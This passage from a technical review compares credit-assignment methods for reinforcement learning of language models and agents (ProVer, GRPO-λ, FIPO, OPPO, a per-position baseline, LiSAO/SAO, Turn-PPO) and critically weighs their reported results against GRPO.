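*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents ProVer, a method for training agents that act over many turns. ProVer samples continuations around one short stretch of turns per group. When some but fewer than half of a group's eight attempts succeed, a separate language model compares a success with the failures and proposes up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The policy then makes eight new attempts from just before that stretch and eight from just after it. If the attempts from after the stretch succeed more often, ProVer adds the difference in success rate to the GRPO advantage of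 the tokens in the stretch.

The team trained two small Qwen models on household tasks in a text simulator, purchases on a mock shopping site, and questions that require searching. One control used ProVer's extra attempts to make the GRPO groups larger. Another kept the continuations and the bonus but picked the stretch at random.

| Average success on the three tasks (%) | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
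|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with the extra attempts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO-tree | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| ProVer, random stretch | – | 59.7 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Matching the number of attempts is the right control, and few studies of finer credit include it. Here it shows that the extra attempts alone did not produce the gain. But ProVer's 4B runs generated only 2.4% to 16.8% more tokens than GRPO, so the comparison gives little evidence about what GRPO could do with a much larger budget.

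The random control is more informative. ProVer discards negative estimates, so chance alone can produce bonuses. At a success rate of 0.5, a stretch that changes nothing would still earn a bonus 40% of the time, and the average bonus over all such stretches would be 0.10. The random version has the same flaw but produced no gain, so the choice of stretch seems to matter. However, the bonuses also differed between the two versions. On the search task, 62.5% of the judge's proposals earned one, compared with 19.5% of the random ones.

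The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also supplies knowledge that the rewards do not contain. This is like a light form of process supervision, in which the judge picks out a step and the continuations check its claim. A stronger judge did not improve results. The average was 62.4% with the full GPT-5.4 as judge and 62.8% with a local 9-billion-parameter model.

In the table's independent rerun of SPO, both versions did worse than GRPO with the smaller model and about as well with the larger one, although SPO-chain beat GRPO on the shopping task at both sizes. The rerun shows that SPO's gains do not carry over reliably to other tasks. It does not refute the earlier results, because Guo and colleagues tested SPO on mathematics, and Jung and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

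### Weights that depend on position

Other methods sample nothing extra and redistribute the credit that GRPO already gives. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, start from GAE, in which each token's advantage is a weighted sum of later surprises $\delta_t$. Reversing the order of the sums gives the same update in another form:

$$\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t \delta_t\sum_{l=0}^{t}\lambda^l\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{t-l}\mid s_{t-l})$$

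Each surprise now reaches back to the tokens before it, with weights that fade by a factor of λ per token. Computing the surprises takes a critic, so GRPO-λ puts the response's ordinary GRPO advantage in place of every $\delta_t$. (Despite the name, this is unrelated to the λ-GRPO of Sullivan and Koller.)

That substitution removes the information about steps. If every $\delta_t$ is the same number, a token that is $m$ places from the end, counting itself, gets that number times

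$$1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{m-1}=\frac{1-\lambda^m}{1-\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.99, the weight is 1 for the last token, 50 for a token 69 places from the end, and nearly 100 for tokens more than a few hundred places back. Until clipping takes effect, GRPO-λ is GRPO with a larger update and relatively less weight on the end of the response.

The gains were real but modest. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and several training sets, accuracy rose as follows:

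| Model | GRPO (%) | GRPO-λ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-3B | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.9 | 45.1 |

One of the team's variants suggests the placement of the credit is not the cause. It gives each token a weight that rises with the number of tokens before it, from 1 for the first token toward 100 for later ones. This nearly reverses the pattern, yet the two versions performed about equally well on average.

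They share a much larger update. An optimiser such as AdamW cancels most of a constant factor, but the factor still weakens any penalty for moving away from the reference model, because the penalty does not grow with it. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that their policies moved further from the reference model than GRPO's, and much further still once they limited negative advantages to −0.1. A change in effective step size is therefore a better explanation than credit assignment. The two methods took about the same time to train, so extra compute is not the explanation.

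The same paper contains a bound on how far GRPO's baseline errs at later tokens. It states that

$$V(s_0)-V(s_t)\;\le\;1-\prod_{k<t}\big(1-\pi_\theta(\text{end}\mid s_k)\big)$$

where the right side is the chance that the response would have ended before token $t$. For a single response this cannot be right. Dividing by x lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2 at a point where the response has no chance of ending. A weaker statement does hold for the average over all responses still unfinished at token $t$. If 10% of responses have ended by then, the average value of the others is at most 0.1 below the value of the prompt.

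The group mean is thus a fair baseline on average until responses start to end, but it can be far off for any single response. These errors add noise but no bias, as with any valid baseline. When the team built the bound into the advantage, results got worse.

### Weights that depend on the last update

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FIPO*, from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, argue that uniform credit makes responses stop growing. Their method modifies DAPO, which makes several updates from each batch of responses. After the first of these the policy has already changed, and FIPO measures the change in the log-probability of every token, $\Delta\log p_k$. Leaving out a filter for extreme values, each token's advantage is then multiplied by

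$$f_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\exp\sum_{k\ge t}2^{-(k-t)/32}\,\Delta\log p_k,\;1,\;1.2\Big)$$

A token gets extra credit if training has just made the text after it more likely, and the influence of that later text halves every 32 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B, trained this way on DAPO's problems with up to 20,480 tokens per response, scored 56% on AIME 2024 and 43% on AIME 2025, compared with 50% and 38% for DAPO. Its average response grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000, while DAPO's levelled off near 4,000.

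Better credit seems unlikely to have caused this. The weights reflect what the optimiser has just done and contain no new evidence about which steps led to right answers. They also barely differ, since no token can get more than 1.2 times the credit of another in the same response. A rise of only 0.4% in the probability of each following token is enough to reach the cap.

FIPO also used 64 prompts per update, while the DAPO baseline used 32, so FIPO made half as many updates from each batch and its data were less stale. When Ma and colleagues ran FIPO with 32 prompts per update, one run reached about 60%, but in others the responses stopped getting longer, as they had with DAPO. The weights alone were evidently not enough to keep responses growing. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that using more prompts per update keeps more tokens inside the clipping limits. Loosening the upper clipping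 limit or allowing 25,000 tokens also made responses grow quickly at first, but accuracy improved little.

Longer responses may themselves account for the higher scores. The FIPO model's responses were two and a half times as long as the DAPO model's, both in training and in the test, so it used more compute. The FIPO model's entropy also rose steadily during training.

The results were partly null for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses stayed near 1,200 tokens. FIPO scored 40% on AIME 2024 against 36% for DAPO, and 19% against 18% on AIME 2025, with twice as many responses per prompt. This run allowed weights from 0.8 to 1.2. With the 32B model's range of 1 to 1.2, FIPO scored 36% on AIME 2024, no better than DAPO. Changing the half-life from 32 tokens to other values between 8 and 256 made no consistent difference, which would be surprising if the weights identified decisive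 steps.

### Values from the model's own probabilities

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, estimate the chance of success at every token without training a critic or sampling continuations. The model reads each response twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the correct answer added to it. If a token becomes more likely when the model knows the answer, OPPO counts it as evidence that the response is on its way there. It adds the evidence to a running total in log-odds, the same form that TPPO's critic uses:

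$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}=\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}+\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid\text{text so far, answer})}{\pi(y_t\mid\text{text so far})}$$

The total starts from the group's success rate, and a token's raw credit is the change in $V$. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the token's probability among failures, but OPPO divides by its overall probability, so the estimated changes are too small.

Before it updates the policy, OPPO overrides the sign of the raw credit. Every token in a right answer gets positive credit and every token in a wrong answer gets negative credit, whatever direction the estimate moved in. For response 4, with a perfect scorer and each step treated as one token, this gives:

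| Step in response 4 | True advantage | OPPO's raw credit | After the sign change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by x | −0.30 | −0.21 | +0.21 |
| Notices x = 0 | +0.75 | +0.37 | +0.37 |
| Answers "two" | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

OPPO correctly finds the two steps that matter but rewards both, giving the mistake a larger reward than the harmless final step. It then normalises across the group. Averaging over many responses would still penalise the division, as it does in GRPO.

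Without the override, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%, and the reward collapsed after about 150 updates. The version that could have penalized mistakes in correct answers therefore did worse than uniform credit, probably because its credit estimates were poor. The team found that the scores reflected superficial links with the answer.

With the override, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 46.4% to 49.5% on AIME 2024 and from 54.0% to 58.5% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. Most of this improvement depended on the running total. When the team used each token's evidence by itself, AIME accuracy was 46.5%, practically the same as GRPO's. The running total shrinks the credit once the outcome looks settled, so it removes noise from the tokens after the decisive step, much as an accurate baseline would.

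OPPO needs only one more pass over each response and generates no extra ones. But it uses the reference answer as an input, while GRPO uses it only to compute the reward. A variant that uses a 32-billion-parameter model for scoring reached 51.3%, though part of that gain may be due to learning from a larger model.

It also has the most direct evidence that the benefit grows with length, from MATH-500:

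| Response length in tokens | GRPO (%) | OPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| 257–512 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| 513–1,024 | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| More than 1,024 | 52.0 | 62.8 |

Longer responses belong to harder problems, which leave more room for improvement. Even so, OPPO's failure rate is 6% lower than GRPO's in the top row and about 23% lower in the bottom row. But the two methods produce responses of different lengths, so a row may not contain the same problems for both. All the lengths are also short for a reasoning model. The AIME scores need some caution too, because a separate table in the paper puts GRPO at 26.7% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, though OPPO still leads there.

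### A baseline for each position

If noise reduction alone could produce gains this large, credit assignment would not be needed to explain any of them. Li and colleagues derived the method in *The Optimal Token Baseline* purely to reduce noise, so its results offer a way to check this.

A group mean counts every response equally, although some responses have much larger gradients than others and so contribute more noise. The new baseline gives those responses more weight. For each token $y$ that the policy writes, the program computes

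$$w = 1-2\pi(y)+\sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens $v$. This stands in for the squared size of the token's gradient. For an even choice between two tokens it is 0.5, and for a token that the policy picked with 99% confidence over a single alternative it is 0.0002. Adding up $w$ over the first $t$ tokens of response $i$ gives $W_{i,t}$, and the baseline at position $t$ is

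$$B_t=\frac{\sum_i R_i\,W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}}$$

Suppose the four algebra responses, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, have accumulated weights of 20, 60, 40 and 40 by token 200. The baseline at that token is (20 + 40)/160, or 0.375, instead of the group mean of 0.5. Right answers get an advantage of +0.625 and wrong ones −0.375, so the erratic response 2 has a smaller effect than it would with the group mean.

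The advantage now changes from token to token, but this is not step-level credit. At any position, all the right answers in a group share one advantage and all the wrong ones share another. The baseline does not depend on the content of the text, so it cannot separate good steps from bad ones.

With Qwen3-8B-Base and responses of up to 8,192 tokens, the results were:

| Best score during training (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
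|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.4 | 25.3 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| One weighted baseline per group | 33.1 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| Weighted baseline at each position | 37.3 | 30.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

The largest gains over GRPO, 5.9 and 5.0 points on the two AIME sets, are about as large as FIPO's gains over DAPO. Achieving them requires no extra responses and no reference answer except the one used to compute the reward. On AIME 2025, a single weighted baseline, which assigns credit as uniformly as GRPO does, achieved nearly all of the improvement.

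Much of the benefit came from stability. Partway through training, GRPO's gradients surged and its accuracy collapsed, while the new method kept improving. Groups of 4 responses then did about as well as groups of 32, with 66% fewer tokens. Training also stayed stable when the team doubled the token limit to about 16,000, but that doesn't show that the lead over GRPO grows with length.

The method has some bias because a response's own reward enters its baseline with a weight that depends on the token being judged. With a plain group mean, including that reward only causes a harmless rescaling. The team considers the bias negligible, which is more plausible for groups of 32 than for groups of 4.

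### Lost credit or ordinary noise?

The clearest sign of recovered credit would be a method that penalises a mistake inside a right answer and does better because of it. Most of these methods cannot do that:

| Method | Samples extra continuations | Uses the answer beyond the reward | Credit for dividing by x in response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Yes | No | Negative, if a boundary isolates the step |
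| ProVer | Yes, for one stretch per group | No, but adds an outside judge | Positive |
| GRPO-λ | No | No | Positive |
| FIPO | No | No | Positive |
| OPPO | No | Yes | Positive |
| Optimal token baseline | No | No | Positive |

A method can also recover credit by giving decisive steps a larger share, as ProVer and OPPO try to do. ProVer has the best evidence, because applying the same procedure to random stretches gained nothing. SPO's remaining gain of 3.1 points on GSM8K when both methods use the mask also supports this, though some of that gain may come from the better baseline that sampled values provide. Both results suggest that uniform credit wastes some information that step-level credit can recover. SPO's result comes from short solutions and ProVer's from agents that work in turns, so neither measures the loss in a single long chain of reasoning.

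The gains from GRPO-λ and FIPO more likely come from changes in the optimisation than from better credit assignment. OPPO is an intermediate case because it uses real evidence about steps but gains mainly by reducing the influence of tokens that no longer matter. The optimal token baseline can raise AIME scores by five or six points without any information about the steps, so gains of that size are weak evidence that GRPO had lost credit assignment.

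The evidence on length is also mixed. OPPO's advantage grew with response length, SPO-tree's almost disappeared when the test allowed longer responses, and FIPO changed the response length itself. Apart from the rerun of SPO, all these gains come from the inventors' own experiments. A stricter test would give GRPO enough extra responses per update to bring its noise down to that of the method with finer credit. ProVer's control is a step toward this test, but its budget was too small to close the gap.

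## Comparisons on tasks with many turns and tool calls

Agents that repair software or shop online work in turns. In each turn, the model writes some text and a command, then reads the response from a program or website before it continues. An attempt can contain dozens of decisions but receive only a single score at the end. *T2SPO* (2026) gives an example of uniform credit in which an agent makes a redundant search and then buys the right product, and GRPO reinforces both the search and the purchase.

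Zhang lists typical sizes for such tasks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 1 | 200–800 |
| Hard competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household and shopping simulations | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

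In a survey, Zhang considers uniform credit workable for single-turn reasoning, where few decisions are critical. For an agent with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower.

This estimate is a heuristic based on the argument that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns. The standard deviation would then grow only as the square root, so 100 turns would make the ratio 10 times worse, unless the ratio compares squared sizes. The estimate also counts a chain of thought as one action, although 20,000 tokens of reasoning contain many choices. Elsewhere in the revised survey, Zhang writes that the variance has no "universal horizon-only multiplier", because it also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions are related.

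### What changes when the environment replies

The proof that uniform credit averages out still holds when the model calls tools. The policy does not generate the tools' replies, so training does not adjust their probabilities, and the argument about the model's own tokens is unchanged. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese retailer JD.com, proves this for GRPO, assuming fresh responses and no clipping.

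However, tools can add a new source of noise. When a tool's reply is partly random, the change in the probability of success across a step reflects luck in the reply as well as the step's advantage.

Suppose an agent with a 0.5 chance of success runs a search. Half the time the results raise the chance to 0.9, and half the time they mislead the agent and lower it to 0.3. The average chance after the search is 0.6, so the search has an advantage of +0.1. A perfect critic at λ = 0 credits the search with +0.4 or −0.2, depending on the results. Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.5 gives it +0.5 in the 60% of attempts that succeed and −0.5 in the rest. Both methods average +0.1, but the variance is 0.09 with the critic and 0.24 without. Bai and colleagues note that not every tool adds this randomness, since a program may always return the same output for the same input.

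Tools also make it harder to replace a critic with fresh continuations, as VinePPO does. A trainer can resume a text from any point, but to resume an agent's attempt, it must restore the files, web pages and databases the agent was using. Zhang points out that a page may have changed since the agent first visited it.

### Mathematics with and without Python

Bai and colleagues used the same training system to compare GRPO with a critic method on single-turn and tool-use tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the single-turn version the model wrote one solution, and in the tool version it could also run Python code, over at most 16 turns. The reward depended on the final answer, with a penalty for responses near the 32,768-token limit.

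The team disabled Qwen3's thinking mode, so neither version tests the long chains of thought that the model produces in this mode before it answers.

The critic method, LiSAO, is a simplified copy of Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), which Hou, Li and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. "Asynchronous" means that the model keeps generating responses while the trainer updates it, so a single response may come from several versions of the policy. LiSAO samples one response per prompt and takes its baseline from a critic. It sets λ by length-adaptive GAE with α = 1.5, the setting that relies least on the critic of those Wei and colleagues tested.

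SAO pretrains its critic on a large scale, but neither that critic nor the procedure for building it is public. LiSAO instead starts with a copy of the policy, gives it a new output for predicting values, and trains it for only ten steps before the policy starts to learn. The average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 was:

| Task | Training step | GRPO (%) | LiSAO (%) | LiSAO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
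| Single-turn | 100 | 35.1 | 25.2 | −9.9 |
| Single-turn | 500 | 63.6 | 61.9 | −1.7 |
| With Python | 100 | 51.4 | 45.4 | −6.0 |
| With Python | 500 | 61.8 | 63.2 | +1.4 |

In the single-turn task, GRPO's lead grew to 11.1 points at step 200, then shrank. With Python, LiSAO ended ahead on the problems from all three years.

The final differences are too small to settle either ranking. The three competitions have 90 problems, and the team sampled 16 answers to each, so a lead of 1.4 points is about 20 of 1,440 answers. Random variation in the sampled answers alone could give that lead a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Variation between training runs would add to that error, and the team reports no repeated runs.

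### Does the untrained critic explain the gap?

When the policy started learning at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 in the single-turn task and −5 with Python. This means the variance of its errors was about four and six times what a constant prediction would have given. Explained variance reached zero around step 30 in the single-turn task and around step 36 with Python. With Python, it then rose to about 0.4 by step 200.

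Bai and colleagues conclude that LiSAO started slowly because its critic was untrained. They attribute the later results to the structure of the tasks. They argue that a critic has little to distinguish within a single solution that gets one final reward, so the group mean is already a good enough baseline. In tasks with tools, a trained critic can distinguish an early plan from a tool call or a later mistake.

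The timing supports the first explanation in the Python task, where LiSAO was behind from the start and caught up as its critic improved. The explanation fits the single-turn task less well, because LiSAO kept pace with GRPO for about 50 steps and fell behind when its critic's explained variance was already positive. At step 200, LiSAO solved about 68% of its training problems, compared with 83% for GRPO. Something other than the untrained critic must have contributed, unless the early updates did damage that appeared only later.

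The evidence that the critic learned to separate turns is weak. VinePPO found that explained variance can rise because a critic distinguishes easy problems from hard ones. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that explained variance in its own curves also depends on how much the rewards vary and which attempts the policy makes. At α = 1.5, even a perfect critic would reward the division by x in the long version of response 4.

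Other differences between the runs could have affected the results. The Python runs started from a different version of Qwen3-4B, which had been taught to use tools, so the contrast between the two tasks is not due to tools alone. Within each task, GRPO trained on 16 prompts per update with eight responses each, and LiSAO on 128 prompts with one response each. The two methods also used different rules for limiting updates.

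GRPO's data were also staler. It could not use a response until the other seven to the same prompt were finished, and the policy kept updating in the meantime. Nearly all the tokens it learned from came from a policy more than one version old. LiSAO could use each response as soon as it was complete, which also saved time. On eight GPUs, 500 steps with Python took LiSAO 35.5 hours, compared with 39.6 for GRPO under the faster of two hardware allocations. This advantage of using a critic in asynchronous training comes from sampling one response at a time, not from better credit assignment.

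### Starting with group means

Li2SAO, the method named in the paper's title, delays using the critic. Training starts with groups of eight responses and GRPO's advantages, while the critic is trained to predict how each response will compare with its group. Once the critic can distinguish right answers from wrong ones reliably enough, training switches permanently to one response per prompt and the critic's advantages. It switched at step 142 in the single-turn task and step 137 with Python.

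Li2SAO finished with 67.0% in the single-turn task and 64.6% with Python, ahead of GRPO and LiSAO in both. The critic may not be the reason, because in the single-turn task Li2SAO already led GRPO by 7.4 points at step 100, when its policy was still learning from group means. The different limits on updates may explain that early lead, or it may be due to chance.

One of the team's ablations suggests that chance has a large effect on the results. When they changed what the critic was trained to predict, single-turn accuracy on AIME 2025 at step 100 was 29.4% instead of 39.0%. Bai and colleagues say that this gap emerged before the switch, while the policy's advantages still came from the group. If two runs with the same rule for updating the policy can differ by almost ten points, a difference of one or two points between GRPO and LiSAO is weak evidence that either method is better.

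The team also trained two models with 30 billion parameters to repair software, in attempts of up to 300 turns with a context of 128,000 tokens. They made 200 updates from 256 attempts each, then tested the models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified:

| Problems solved (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.6 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | 24.6 | 52.8 |
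| GSPO | 25.8 | 53.6 |
| LiSAO | 25.4 | 53.2 |
| Li2SAO | 27.2 | 54.2 |

LiSAO solved only four more problems than GRPO with one model and two more with the other. If uniform credit worked less well as the number of turns grew, GRPO should have been furthest behind on these tasks. GSPO, which also gives a whole attempt the same credit, did slightly better than LiSAO with both models. Li2SAO solved 13 and 7 more problems than GRPO. But no method improved either model by more than 5.6 points, so these runs could hardly have shown large differences between methods.

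### SAO with a pretrained critic

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, tested the full version of SAO, which Z.AI also used to train its GLM-5.2 model. They pretrain the critic, update it twice for each policy update, and freeze its attention layers, which they had found unstable to train. When they compute advantages, they skip the text that tools return and link the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next.

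SAO also changes how training handles stale data. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. If the ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs), SAO leaves the token out of the update, whether its advantage is positive or negative. This masking needs no critic, so the team could add it to GRPO.

They trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B model that had learned to combine reasoning with Python, and allowed up to 128,000 tokens per attempt:

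| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its row gives the last scores before the collapse. Masking prevented this and raised the average by 11.9 points, although every token in an attempt still received the same credit. SAO added another 4.0 points. Most of the gap between ordinary GRPO and SAO therefore came from better handling of stale data.

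On SWE-bench Verified, SAO solved 29.8% of the problems and GRPO with masking solved 27.0%, a difference of 14 problems out of 500. The model solved 23.0% before training.

SAO and masked GRPO performed about equally well until around step 400, and then SAO did better. LiSAO's mathematics runs ended at step 500, so they may have been too short to show a similar effect.

Both methods used 128 attempts per update, but GRPO's attempts covered 16 different prompts and SAO's covered 128. Batch size may also matter, since PPO led at 128 attempts per update but not at 2,048 in Wei and colleagues' terminal-agent runs. Hou and colleagues did not try larger batches.

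Their ablations provide a partial check on the number of prompts:

| Version | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All of the critic's parameters trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, without the masking | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| No critic, average of the prompt's last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The last version also samples one response per prompt, yet it scored far below GRPO with masking, so a wider range of prompts was evidently not enough without a good baseline. Its baseline, the average of a prompt's earlier rewards, was a weak substitute for a critic. Those rewards come from earlier passes through the training problems, when the policy was less capable, so their average lags behind the current success rate. In a separate simulation, the team changed the preferred writing style during training,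 and a running average of recent rewards adapted more slowly than the critic.

A critic that reads only the prompt, like SPPO's, would have been a more informative control. It could adapt as the policy changes but would give every turn the same value, so comparing it with SAO would show whether assigning credit within an attempt helps. Without that comparison, SAO's 4.0-point lead could come from a better estimate of each problem's difficulty.

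VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps, sooner than ordinary GRPO. A critic thus gave no protection against the instability that stale data cause.

### One value per token or one per turn

Hou and colleagues also tried giving all the tokens in a turn the same advantage, based on the change in value from one turn to the next. After 400 steps, the better of two such versions reached 87.3% on AIME 2025, while ordinary SAO, which computes an advantage for each token, reached 89.8%. They suggest the finer signal helps the model learn the logical transitions within its reasoning.

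Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, reached the opposite conclusion on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They argue that an ordinary critic has to handle two very different transitions, because the text grows by one token at a time within a turn but by a whole block when the environment replies. Their critic predicts value once per turn, after the environment's reply, and the change in value becomes the advantage of the model's entire next response.

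They found that this version worked better than token-level PPO, which was more robust than GRPO. GRPO's training often collapsed suddenly, especially when Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length before each action. These collapses do not establish that uniform credit made GRPO unstable. Long reasoning made training in these tasks unstable more generally, and Hou and colleagues' GRPO also collapsed until they changed how it handled stale tokens.

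The two studies differ in models, tasks and training systems, so their results do not show which unit is best. A turn in WebShop may contain one simple decision, such as which product to open, whereas a turn in SAO's mathematics runs can contain a long argument in which some steps help and others hurt.

### A game of more than 100 turns

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to play the video game Super Mario Land. At each turn, the model receives the current screen, writes out its reasoning and chooses which buttons to press. A level can take more than 100 turns. The critic is a small image network that takes only the screen as input, so it adds far less computation than a second language model would.

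The team compared the algorithms on one difficult stretch of the first level, which starts with a tall pipe and two enemies. Each attempt lasted at most 80 turns, and each update used 128 attempts. PPO improved strongly and steadily, while the critic-free methods were unstable and gained little.

The result has limited relevance to final-answer training because the critic did not have to trace one final score back through 100 decisions. The model received a reward after every turn for how far Mario had moved forward. PPO also discounted later rewards by 5% per turn, so progress made 20 turns later counted for only about a third as much.

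The most useful comparison is between PPO and Reinforce++, a critic-free method. Both credited each turn with the discounted progress that followed it. PPO subtracted the critic's prediction for the current screen, while Reinforce++ subtracted the batch average. Nearly everything else was the same, so the large gap between them is good evidence that making the baseline depend on the situation can matter a great deal. The gap is not evidence for bootstrapping, because PPO used the rewards actually received and used the critic only for the baseline.

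The only critic-free method that visibly improved was a version of GRPO that gave every turn the same credit, based on total progress. The versions with separate credit for each turn did worse. This may be partly because GRPO's turn-by-turn version normalised rewards by subtracting the average progress per turn. That in effect penalised every extra turn, so a slow but safe attempt could receive less reward than one in which Mario died early. Even so, the failure of Reinforce++ suggests that finer credit does not help much if the baseline is poor.

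The full training run used attempts of up to 400 turns. Average progress over five levels rose from 270 to 1,512 units, out of a possible 2,316. The team did not run a critic-free method at that length, so the claim that critics are needed beyond 100 turns is based on the shorter comparison.

### From tool use to one long chain of thought

Results from these tasks apply only partly to uninterrupted reasoning. Noise arises in the same way in both cases, because a single score is used to train many choices. If a critic helps an agent by providing a more accurate baseline, it could help a reasoning model for the same reason.

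Feedback from the environment can make a critic more accurate. A failed test or an error message is strong evidence that an attempt has gone wrong, and a critic can use it as soon as it arrives. The screen in Super Mario Land similarly shows whether Mario is about to fall into a gap. In an uninterrupted proof, a critic has to find the mistake without such feedback, which may be as hard as solving the problem. Measurements of critics on mathematics suggest that they often fail to do this, so good results with tools may overstate how much a critic can help with pure reasoning.

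Some of GRPO's difficulties with agents also have little to do with the length of the reasoning. A slow website or a long test run can delay a whole group, and an unlucky search result can ruin an attempt even when the model made no mistake. Long chains of thought also vary in length, which delays asynchronous training. However, a trainer can avoid stale data by waiting for every response before each update, although this leaves processors idle.

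Among the tool experiments, SAO's mathematics runs come closest to long reasoning because the model could write up to 128,000 tokens and reasoned between calls to Python. SAO did not include a single-turn version of these runs, so we cannot tell whether the critic's advantage would remain without the tool. Bai and colleagues ran a single-turn version with a smaller model, and GRPO led for most of training. However, they disabled thinking and used an untrained critic, so their result is not a fair test of critics on long reasoning either. The single-turn comparisons with VAPO and BPCO are more direct evidence.

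## What laboratories use in large training runs, and what that shows

A laboratory usually trains its largest models once, with one method. If the model turns out well, the method was good enough at that scale. If the laboratory switches methods for its next model, its engineers judged the new one better. Neither case includes a controlled comparison, so neither can show that credit assignment was the reason.

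### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, shows that a model can learn long reasoning with uniform credit. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and applied GRPO directly to a base model, rewarding only the final answer and the layout. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the model took the most common of 16 answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, into the thousands of tokens, and it began to check its own work, although it was not rewarded specifically for doing so. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example from partway through the run, in which the model squared both sides of an equation with nested square roots, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, then stopped to recheck its steps.

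The rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence of good learning than the longer responses, which are weak evidence on their own because GRPO's original formula also encourages long wrong answers.

The run trained on about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 updates, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions. If the noise scale was near the 30,000 implied by Tencent's measurements on a smaller model, the gradient estimated from each batch of 512 responses would have had an expected cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the true gradient. Individual updates would then have been mostly noise, and the model would have learned because the useful part added up over thousands of them.

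DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, and accuracy and response length jumped. Training with uniform credit evidently still worked at the higher limit. But part of the jump may have come from allowing responses to finish that the old limit would have cut off before they reached an answer, which would raise accuracy without further learning.

Checking one's work is also an easy habit for GRPO to reinforce, because it can appear in responses to almost any problem and so builds up credit over millions of responses. The run is weaker evidence on whether GRPO can pick out a rare step that determines success on one kind of problem. DeepSeek's comparison with PPO used a far smaller model, so we don't know whether a critic would have reached 77.9% with fewer responses.

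### Critic-free training after R1

Other large projects also trained without a critic. *APPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists ByteDance's DAPO and MiniMax-M1's CISPO. CISPO caps the weights that correct for stale data instead of dropping tokens from the update, so improbable tokens still contribute.

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, still used GRPO for reasoning in GLM-5, released in 2026. According to BestHub's *How GLM‑5 Breaks New Ground with Sparse Attention and Asynchronous RL*, a secondary account, GLM-5 combined GRPO with IcePop to train on mathematics, science, code and tool use. IcePop ignores tokens whose probability has moved outside a fixed range. SAO's masking is a simpler version of the same idea.

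It has become harder to tell which algorithm taught a model to reason. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recipe that DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and others use. The laboratory first trains several specialist models, then trains a student model to match them on responses the student generates. The specialists' probabilities give the student a separate signal at every token, so this last stage does not have to spread one final score over a long response. The specialists still had to learn from rewards, and readers cannot tell from the name of the last stage whether they were trained with critics.

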